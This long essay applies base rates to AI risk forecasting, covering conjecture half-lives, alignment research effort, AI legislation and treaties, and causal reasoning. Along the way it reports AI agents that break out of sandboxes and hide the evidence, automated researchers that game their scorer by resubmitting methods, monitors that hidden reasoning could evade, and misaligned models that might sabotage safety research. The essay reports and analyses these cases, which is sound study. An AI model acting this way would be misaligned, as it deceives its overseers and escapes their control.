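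The record supports the critics on visibility. A boiler explosion was obvious to everyone near the dock, but an AI accident can be harder to detect or trace. Hugging Face reported its breach five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. AISI's agents were active from 25 July until general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI is now checking old tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Unlike a boiler, an agent can also hide evidence of a fault. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

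The lessons also spread slowly. AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI's announcement, in a test that still allowed open internet access. Four days is little time to respond, and AISI had allowed this access deliberately, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment. But AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

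The largest difference between steamboats and AI may be how well experience with old machines carries over to new ones, which a learning curve depends on. Langlois and colleagues think steamboat engines improved steadily because builders settled early on one basic design, so a repair that worked on one boat worked on the next. AI developers release more capable models every few months, and a precaution that was sufficient for one model may fail with its successor.

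AISI could test this by repeating the challenge with each new generation of models under the same conditions, in a closed copy of the internet. A falling rate would be the best evidence yet for LeCun's view, but it might only mean that newer models had become better at recognising tests, because AISI cannot tell whether its agents took a given action to be real or part of a fictional test.

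## How long hard research problems took, as a guide to AI alignment

After a boiler exploded, steamboat owners could fix the design, but many researchers think developers have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, before AI becomes much more capable than people. If alignment is an unsolved research problem, how long other research problems took may suggest how long alignment will take.

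### The half-life of a conjecture

The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when each was posed and resolved (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The group updated the list in 2020.

To measure how long conjectures stay open, AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It includes the unsolved conjectures, which are often the hardest and which an average over the solved ones would leave out. For each age, it finds the share of conjectures still open at that age that stayed open a little longer. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the fraction still open at that age. A conjecture posed 50 years ago and still unsolved counts up to age 50 and then drops out of the calculation.

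An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely, so about half of the conjectures were still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. Bergal rounds the half-life to about 100 years. This is the pattern you would expect if every open conjecture had the same chance of a solution each year. With a half-life of *h* years, the chance of a solution within *t* years is

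1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

A half-life of 100 years gives a 7% chance in any ten years, and one of 117 years gives 6%. The 117-year half-life implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 170, the figure Davidson used for conjectures when he chose his prior for AGI.

Under this model, a conjecture that has been open for 300 years is as likely to be solved in the next decade as one posed last week. That is a little surprising, because mathematicians should solve the easy ones first and leave the hard ones. Bergal mentions that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which could hide such a pattern. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because conjectures often become famous for being hard, so ordinary research problems may take much less than a century.

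### Other lists, other answers

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems for the new century. Two are too vague to settle. By a common count, nine of the other 21 now have generally accepted solutions, nine have partial or disputed solutions, and three were open at the start of 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians solved one in the next 26 years.

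Some large engineering projects look much faster. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb about three years after it began in 1942, and Apollo put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal. But physicists have worked on fusion power since the early 1950s, and no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

The table applies the constant-chance model to each list. The Hilbert row uses the share of problems still open after 100 years, and the Millennium row uses the share still open after 26 years. The engineering rows divide the number of successes by the total years of work.

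| List | Half-life | Chance of success in any ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures on Wikipedia | 117 years | 6% |
| Hilbert's problems, accepted solutions only | 124 years | 5% |
| Hilbert's problems, with partial and disputed solutions | 36 years | 18% |
| Millennium Prize problems, to August 2026 | 117 years | 6% |
| Manhattan Project and Apollo | 4 years | 84% |
| Manhattan Project, Apollo and fusion | 30 years | 21% |

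The exact match between the Wikipedia and Millennium rows is a coincidence, since one more Millennium solution would have cut the Millennium half-life to 54 years. The engineering rows are even less robust. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, and adding one unfinished project cuts the ten-year chance from 84% to 21%. Both projects also began when the basic science was already known. Counting from the discovery of fission in 1938 and the publication of the rocket equation in 1903 raises their half-life from 4 years to 25.

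The mathematical lists have a different flaw as a guide to alignment, which is that they include disproofs as solutions. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure for telling whether any given equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians consider it solved because Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no such procedure exists, but a proof that nobody can align a superhuman AI system would be terrible news.

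### From the steam engine to P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, which researchers still argue over. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP in between, in order of difficulty. P versus NP, a Millennium problem, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had already described a similar spectrum. At its optimistic end, existing training methods are nearly good enough, and at its pessimistic end, nobody can control a system more capable than people.

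*How Hard a Problem is Alignment*, a 2026 essay, compares alignment with past problems using chatbots' estimates of the work involved. The estimates were 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries for steam-engine safety and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. For the work done on alignment so far, they ranged from 3,600 to 27,000, with a midpoint of about 10,000. The essay's guess is that this is 10–20% of what alignment needs, so the total would be 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam-engine safety but far less than rocketry. These figures are very rough, and the chatbots' estimates differed severalfold.

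The same essay shows why person-years alone don't measure a problem's difficulty. P versus NP has taken only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far, fewer than steam-engine safety. But it is beyond Apollo on Olah's range because it may need an idea that nobody has had, and a government can't reliably get one by hiring more people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks it very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says that training away bad behaviour people can easily detect is at most as hard as building the steam engine. He considers current models well aligned, but people can still read and judge what these models do. They would lose that check with a system much smarter than its overseers. He worries most about training AI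 on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because these tasks reward gaining resources and influence. He had earlier given such training a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and he thinks developers have barely begun it.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* shares LeCun's view that developers can learn from early failures, and therefore expects alignment to be easier. Each aligned model can also help check a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger replies to the commenter that a misaligned model working on safety research could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself. Others point to what models absorb from human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values.

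*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even this level of difficulty could be fatal. In 1769, seventy years after the first commercial steam pump, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. Pumps had never needed brakes, and a superhuman system might need some precaution that weaker systems did not. A reader objected that if developers get only one attempt, alignment is harder than the steam engine. That seems right about Olah's range, but it also means that anyone who places alignment at "steam engine" has already assumed that failures will be survivable. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he does not claim that alignment would be impossible with 100 years and unlimited retries.

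### A problem with a deadline

Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, whereas mathematicians usually agree on what would settle a conjecture. A model can pass every test researchers give it and still behave badly in a situation they did not foresee. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a forecaster has to decide how reliable a system must be before the problem counts as solved. Fusion has a similar ambiguity. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. Physicists considered this a milestone, but it did not produce a power station.

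How long a problem takes also depends on how much effort goes into it. Conjectures often have only a few people working on them, while the number of alignment researchers has grown quickly. If the 10,000 person-years spent on alignment so far are 10–20% of the total needed, the rest would take 100 to 225 years at the average pace since 2001. If the running total instead grew by 25% a year, the remaining work would take only seven to ten years.

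A conjecture can wait, but alignment has to come before AI that people cannot control. If alignment has a half-life of *h* years and such AI has a half-life of *d* years, and neither affects the other, the chance that alignment comes first is

*d* / (*h* + *d*)

Someone who gives uncontrollable AI an even chance of arriving within ten years would set *d* at 10. The Wikipedia half-life then gives alignment an 8% chance of coming first, the engineering list with fusion gives 25%, and the Manhattan Project and Apollo alone give 72%. The formula shows that the deadline matters, but its result also depends on the list, and it is uncertain which list to use. The formula also assumes that when alignment is solved is independent of when uncontrollable AI arrives, which is doubtful because AI is now doing research itself.

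### AI and open problems in mathematics

AI's early results on open problems were modest. Scientific American reported that most of AI's help with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős was sophisticated literature search, though in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had settled a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years.

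OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. This check shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem and, if there is a written paper, that the paper contains the same proof. The table shows how far outsiders had got in checking the main claims by late November, according to two Hindustan Times articles, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

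| Claim | Who made it | State of outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down | OpenAI, September | A team led from Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper differ, though its leader thinks the code does solve the problem |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, October | Proofs released, no outside confirmation reported |
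| Yang–Mills theory exists, half of a Millennium problem | OpenAI, October | Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted that the Lean code matches the problem, but the written proof is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November | Lean code released, but no outsider had reported confirming that it states the real problem |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November | A numerical certificate the proof depends on is unreleased |

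The Riemann hypothesis is one of the three Hilbert problems that were still open, and had gone unproved for 167 years. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. In early December, the Clay Institute had not decided who would get the prize if the proof was correct, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator.

If both the September result and the Riemann proof hold up, the old half-life of 117 years no longer describes mathematics. With that half-life, the chance that two of the six remaining Millennium problems would be solved within three months is about 1 in 30,000. Even allowing for the fact that these three months were picked in hindsight, the chance of such a quarter at any time since 2000 is only about 1 in 300.

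OpenAI's wider release in October supports the same conclusion. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, each using on average about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model solved roughly 9% of them, more than the 6% that the Wikipedia half-life predicts for a whole decade. The comparison overstates the model's performance, because some of the results are only partial progress and many of the problems were probably easier than famous conjectures.

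AI seems to help most where researchers already had a promising method but too few people to carry it out. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. Witten knows of no such starting point for the other half of the problem, and guesses that its solution is still far off.

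### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI could speed up alignment research too. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents saw one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

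A separate program scored each trained model by how far it had closed the gap between its original score and a perfect score. The program combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues then tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on larger models.

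Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their methods still worked on the hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the 28 human researchers had proposed any, taking about six hours on average. The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The paper's most striking result, that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, also compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents beat the best human idea by only 20%.

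In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This setup is closer to what developers would need in practice, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through long training on other tasks.

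The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The monitor that caught them relied partly on their written reasoning, so it might miss a model that hid its intentions.

Researchers can already measure all ten failures, which puts them near the steam-engine end of Olah's range. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up that kind of work, but very little evidence about the cases that worry Hubinger, where people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Mathematicians can use Lean to reject a flawed proof, however persuasive it looks, but alignment researchers have no similar tool. Physics World points out that posing a problem takes a broader set of skills than solving one, and researchers have not yet stated much of alignment precisely enough for a machine to check the answer.

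Faster alignment research improves the odds of meeting the deadline only if alignment speeds up more than the arrival of uncontrollable AI. If AI makes both happen five times sooner, *h* and *d* each shrink by a factor of five and *d*/(*h* + *d*) stays the same. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will speed up less, because developers get feedback on a model's capabilities more easily than on its alignment.

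## Base rates for laws, treaties and company promises on AI

Governments could also reduce the risk from AI by regulating the companies that build it. Forecasters have far more past cases for laws than for alignment research, because legislatures consider thousands of bills a year and publish what happens to each one.

### Bills in Congress and the states

Members of the US Congress of 2021–22 introduced 15,234 bills, of which 362 (2.4%) became public laws, according to Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). In 1947–48 the rate was 8.4%. But Congress now puts much more into each law, and the average length grew from 2.5 pages to 24 over the same period.

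The next Congress passed only 274 laws, according to GovTrack figures cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip*. Rogers (2025) counts 19,316 bills introduced, which would mean 1.4% became law. But House members introduced about as many bills each as in the previous Congress, so his count probably includes resolutions that cannot become law. The true rate was probably a little under 2%.

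State legislatures pass a larger share of their AI bills. The table takes its 2024 and 2025 figures from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. For 2026, it combines bills introduced up to March, from the anonymous Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), with laws passed up to 1 July, from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

| Bills | Introduced | Became law | Share |
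|---|---|---|---|
| All bills in Congress, 2021–22 | 15,234 | 362 | 2.4% |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| State AI bills, part of 2026 | 1,561 | 109 | 7% |

The figures in the last row will rise, because some legislatures were still sitting in July. By the same point in 2025, states had passed about three quarters of that year's AI laws. The same pattern in 2026 would give about 143 laws and a passage rate of 9%, or lower once bills introduced after March are included. AI bills pass less often than state bills in general, which have an average passage rate of 26% according to Quorum's *State Legislatures Versus Congress*.

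Most of these laws do little to constrain AI companies. Of the 144 from 2025, 67 deal with deepfakes and 27 require nothing of anyone. Only 28 put specific duties on private developers or users of AI, which is 2.3% of the bills introduced that year.

Laws on the most advanced systems, called frontier models, are rarer still. California's governor vetoed one in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law, and in 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill that adds yearly independent audits. Utah's bill cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Three successes in these five attempts would be a rate of 60%,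 but the list omits less-noticed bills that failed in other states.

Legislators can also weaken or postpone a law after passing it. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems never took full effect. Legislators delayed it until mid-2026, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new law as based on notices to the public.

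The European Union's AI Act has followed a similar course. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force in 2024. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2021 that the Act would pass could still have been wrong by years about when companies would have to obey it.

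### Treaties

Treaties usually take longer than laws because each country must agree to the text and then ratify it. The durations in the table start from the year when formal talks or a serious proposal began.

| Treaty | Began | Took effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1999 | 3 |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 2011 | 2016 | 5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1975 | 7 |
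| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1982 | 1989 | 7 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | 1995 | 2005 | 10 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1970 | 12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1997 | 17 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | Not in force | 32 so far |

The median is between seven and ten years. The starting dates are debatable. For example, counting the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the first American and Soviet drafts in 1965 would cut its time from 12 years to five. The list also includes only treaties that countries finished writing, so it leaves out proposals such as the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected.

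The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a worrying precedent for AI. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China have not. Those two countries also have the leading AI companies, so a treaty on advanced AI would achieve little without them, and either could delay it for decades.

Treaties that do take effect often fail to change much. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed likely to improve the others. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that succeeded, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An AI treaty without inspections or penalties would belong with the larger, less successful group of treaties.

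### What disasters change

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912. Within four months, Congress had required passenger ships to keep a constant radio watch and begun licensing radio stations. In January 1914, governments signed an international convention on lifeboats and other safety measures. The First World War stopped the convention from taking effect as planned, and its replacement did not come into force until 1933.

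The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Six months later, a treaty that obliges countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents was in force, compared with a median of at least seven years in the table. Diplomats could work quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. A broader treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations did not take effect until 1996, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

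In both cases, governments acted within months on narrow measures that were easy to agree on or already partly drafted, but took far longer to act on broad ones. People remember these two disasters partly because new rules followed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a disaster leads to regulation. Steamboat boilers, for example, exploded for decades before Congress passed an effective law.

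The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 killed nobody and were much less visible than a sinking ship. They also did not prompt the leading bill in Congress, because Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an early draft from the two lawmakers behind it in June, before the incidents became public. They could still make the bill easier to pass, much as Chernobyl helped the notification treaty.

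### Company promises

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force and is too recent to have a track record.

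In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was just over half of the available points. Companies may do more than they disclose, so the scores are a rough measure of how fully they kept their commitments.

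An average is also a poor guide to the promises that are hardest for a company to keep. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is a single case, but competition gives every leading company the same reason to abandon such a pledge. A forecaster should therefore expect companies to keep a promise to publish a report more often than a promise to stop work while rivals continue.

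### A worked forecast

A forecast of whether Congress will enact a binding law on frontier AI by the end of 2027 depends on what counts as such a law. Here, the law must require developers of frontier models to take safety measures, such as reporting incidents or submitting to audits. This excludes the limits on chip exports to China that lawmakers hoped in November 2026 to add to the year-end defence bill. Those limits might pass within weeks, so counting them would make the forecast much higher.

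Her first reference class is ordinary bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes about five bills, some not yet introduced, that would regulate frontier models directly. If each had an independent 2% chance of becoming law during the two-year Congress, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10%. But the end of 2027 is only halfway through that Congress, and most laws pass late. In 2023, the first year of its Congress, only about 20 bills became law, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill stunner* (2023). That was 7% of the final total of 274. Taking 7% of the 10% chance gives less than 1%.

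Her second class is years in which Congress could have passed such a law and did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 federal laws related to AI from 2016 to 2025. None of them set safety rules for frontier developers, and Congress has not passed a law that does so far in 2026. After 11 years without such a law, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 13 chance, or 8%, for the next year. She could instead start in 2023, when the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI jumped from 18 to 131. With only four years to count, the rule gives 1 in 6, or 17%.

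The first class misleads her because members introduce many bills with no hope of passing them. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) mentions a congressman who introduced 521 funding bills on one day, none of which went any further. The class also misses bills that pass as part of other bills. Congressman Don Bacon introduced 59 bills in 2023–24 and none became law on its own, but Congress put most of the text of 11 of them into other laws. His success rate was 0% by the usual count and 19% with those 11 included.

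The second class avoids both problems because it covers any such law, by whatever route it passed. But using it assumes that 2027 will be like 2016, when few voters cared about AI. She might start from 8%, the lower of the second class's two figures, to give the first class some weight, and then adjust for what has changed.

The November 2026 elections are the main reason for a higher estimate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Another reason is the FRONTIER Act, a detailed bipartisan bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments from developers of the largest models.

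The president is the main reason to lower the estimate. The White House has opposed Utah's bill and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Trump can veto anything stronger. Congress has overridden only 50 of 454 regular vetoes (11%) since 1947, according to Brookings. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

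The two parties also disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk transparency, which is what technology companies want from a federal law. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her changes would make the bill more attractive to Democrats and state legislators, but they would remove much of the industry's reason to support it and may lose Republican votes that the bill needs.

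Suppose she decides that the elections and the existing bill multiply the odds by four, and that the president and the dispute over preemption halve them. Odds of 8 to 92 become 16 to 92, a probability of 15%. She would stay at 8% if she thought the two sets of evidence cancelled out, and reach 30% if she thought they raised the odds fivefold overall. A range of 8% to 30% is reasonable, but the multipliers are her own judgement, and no past frequency supports them.

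Rising public attention is especially hard to turn into a multiplier for the base rate, because so far it has led to more bills but not more laws. State legislators introduced far more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but by July they had passed 109 laws, compared with 121 at the same point a year earlier. Brennen finds that fewer states had passed any AI law, and federal pressure may have discouraged some.

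A forecaster should update the probability that a bill becomes law as it advances. Time reported in 2014 that about 9.4% of bills in Congress get through committee on average. If 2.4% become law, then roughly a quarter of those that clear a committee do, though the two figures come from different years and some laws skip committee. Approval of the FRONTIER Act by a House committee in early 2027 would therefore justify a forecast of at least 25% that it becomes law.

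The exact deadline matters too. The annual defence bill is the most common way for other bills' text to become law, and Congress usually finishes it in December. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, of a defence bill, and the final vote was on 1 January 2021. If the next defence bill included a frontier AI law and was vetoed and overridden on the same schedule, the law would pass on 1 January 2028, one day too late to count for a forecast that closes at the end of 2027.

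## When causal reasoning should override historical frequencies

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to combine how often something has happened with a reason to expect it now. Suppose the event occurred in 1% of similar cases, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%.

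A causal argument is strong evidence only if people rarely find equally convincing arguments for things that never happen, and it is hard to estimate how often they do. If people could make such an argument for every event that happens and for one in 20 that don't, it should multiply the odds by 20, which raises a 1% forecast to about 17%. If they could make one for a third of the events that don't happen, it should only triple the odds, which raises the forecast to about 3%. Two independent arguments that each multiply the odds by 20 would raise it to about 80%, but two that share a doubtful assumption should raise it little more than one would.

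Causal reasoning overrides a base rate when the evidence is so strong that the base rate hardly affects the forecast. In December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth in 2032. By February 2025 they put the chance at about 3%, and within a week new observations of its path had cut that to almost zero. They had little need to know how often asteroids of that size hit the Earth, because they could calculate where this one was going.

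### Conditions for departing from a base rate

Nobody can predict AI as reliably as an orbit, so forecasters need a way to decide how much a causal argument should change their forecasts. One good reason to depart from historical frequencies is that the process that produced them has changed. Marani and colleagues ended their record of epidemics in 1945 for this reason. Yudkowsky applies a strict version of the same idea, relying on past frequencies only when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. But anyone can claim that this time is different, so a forecaster should name the change and look for signs that it has already affected results.

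Forecasters should also give less weight to a base rate from a small or mixed class. A rate based on two growth revolutions, for example, is so uncertain that modest evidence can change it a lot. But a weak base rate doesn't make the rival causal argument stronger. If both are weak, the forecaster should remain very uncertain.

Recent data on the thing being forecast can be a better guide than either causal reasoning or historical frequencies. An insurer prices a new driver's policy from the accidents of similar people, but relies more on the driver's own record as it grows. Similarly, an AI system's recent test scores are a better guide to its scores next year than the history of steam engines.

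The most useful condition is probably that someone has tested the mechanism separately from the forecast. Astronomers had checked the laws of motion on thousands of other orbits before applying them to the asteroid 2024 YR4. Researchers can test parts of the argument that AI will escape human control, such as whether today's agents break rules to finish a task, but they can't test how a superhuman system would behave.

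In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Armstrong (2017) argues that a good causal model should also explain why the past pattern held. His example is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A minister who rewards schools for higher test scores may get higher scores without better-educated children, because schools have other ways to raise scores. Someone who understands this can also predict when the rule will fail. A shoe factory has a reason to fake its output if its manager's bonus depends on it, but no reason to do so just to mislead a central bank about the national economy, because one factory makes almost no difference to the total.

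This test would have helped Kahneman's textbook committee. A member who expected to finish in two years would have had to explain why other teams took at least seven, and why the same causes would not delay this one. Davidson's account of economic growth does fairly well on the test, since it explains both why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years should be able to explain why electricity took about forty years to do so.

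Some patterns hold without anyone agreeing on why. Armstrong thinks Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, has lasted so long and through so many changes of technology that it probably has an explanation, even if nobody has found the right one. He is much more sceptical of Hanson's growth modes, because they rely on very few data points. Each transition also already has its own local explanation, so he says a new collection of documents about the industrial revolution would not change our view of how farming began.

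A commenter replied that a large enough collection might, and that changes in how innovations spread may have caused several of the transitions. The objection is fair because local explanations don't rule out a shared cause, just as a drought can explain why a summer had so many fires even though each had its own spark. But Hanson would need evidence for the shared cause, and two or three transitions provide very little.

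Armstrong makes an exception for outside views about human bias. A tendency to underestimate how long projects take can carry over from railways to software, because people make the estimates in both cases.

### Cases on both sides

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard, who was in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which one neutron makes an atom release two, and each of those does the same to another atom. He applied for a patent in 1934, and a team led by Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

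Rutherford and Szilard both reasoned about causes, although people often tell this story as a victory for causal reasoning over experience. Rutherford's experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard did not know which element would work. He spent years on the wrong ones, and in December 1938, the month chemists in Berlin split uranium, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. In 1933 a forecaster should have taken his idea seriously without being confident in it. By the spring of 1939, experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases more than one neutron, which was a good reason for confidence.

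The early forecasts of Covid-19 are a clearer success for causal reasoning. On 20 February 2020, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. They may have been thinking of SARS and MERS, earlier coronavirus outbreaks that each infected fewer than 10,000 people. The same month, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch predicted that the virus would infect 40% to 70% of people worldwide within about a year. He reasoned from how easily it spread, often through people with mild symptoms. He was right that nobody would contain it, but his figure was probably much too high for the first year, partly because governments shut down much of daily life.

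Base rates would have done better in other cases. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, and world food production kept growing faster than population, as it had since the Second World War.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Nearly ten years later, many hospitals used AI to help read scans but still reported a shortage of radiologists. Hinton has since said he was wrong about the timing and had meant only image analysis. A forecaster could have started from the history of other jobs. The economist James Bessen found that of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation had eliminated only one, lift operator, by 2010.

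In 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2021 they provided almost none. Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so these forecasters were right that the technology could work but underestimated how long it would take.

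The failed forecasts relied on mechanisms that people had only partly tested. Ehrlich knew how fast the population was growing but badly underestimated how much crop yields could rise. Hinton had good evidence that neural networks could classify images, but radiologists also advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Car companies had shown that their cars could handle ordinary traffic but had not shown that they could handle rare emergencies. The epidemiologists of February 2020, by contrast, had data on how the virus itself was spreading.

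This explanation is much easier to find after the event, and writers choose cases like these because they already know the outcomes. A different selection could favour either side. Even a bet agreed in advance can mislead. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper after ten years, and won. Researchers later found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900.

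### The 2022 tournament

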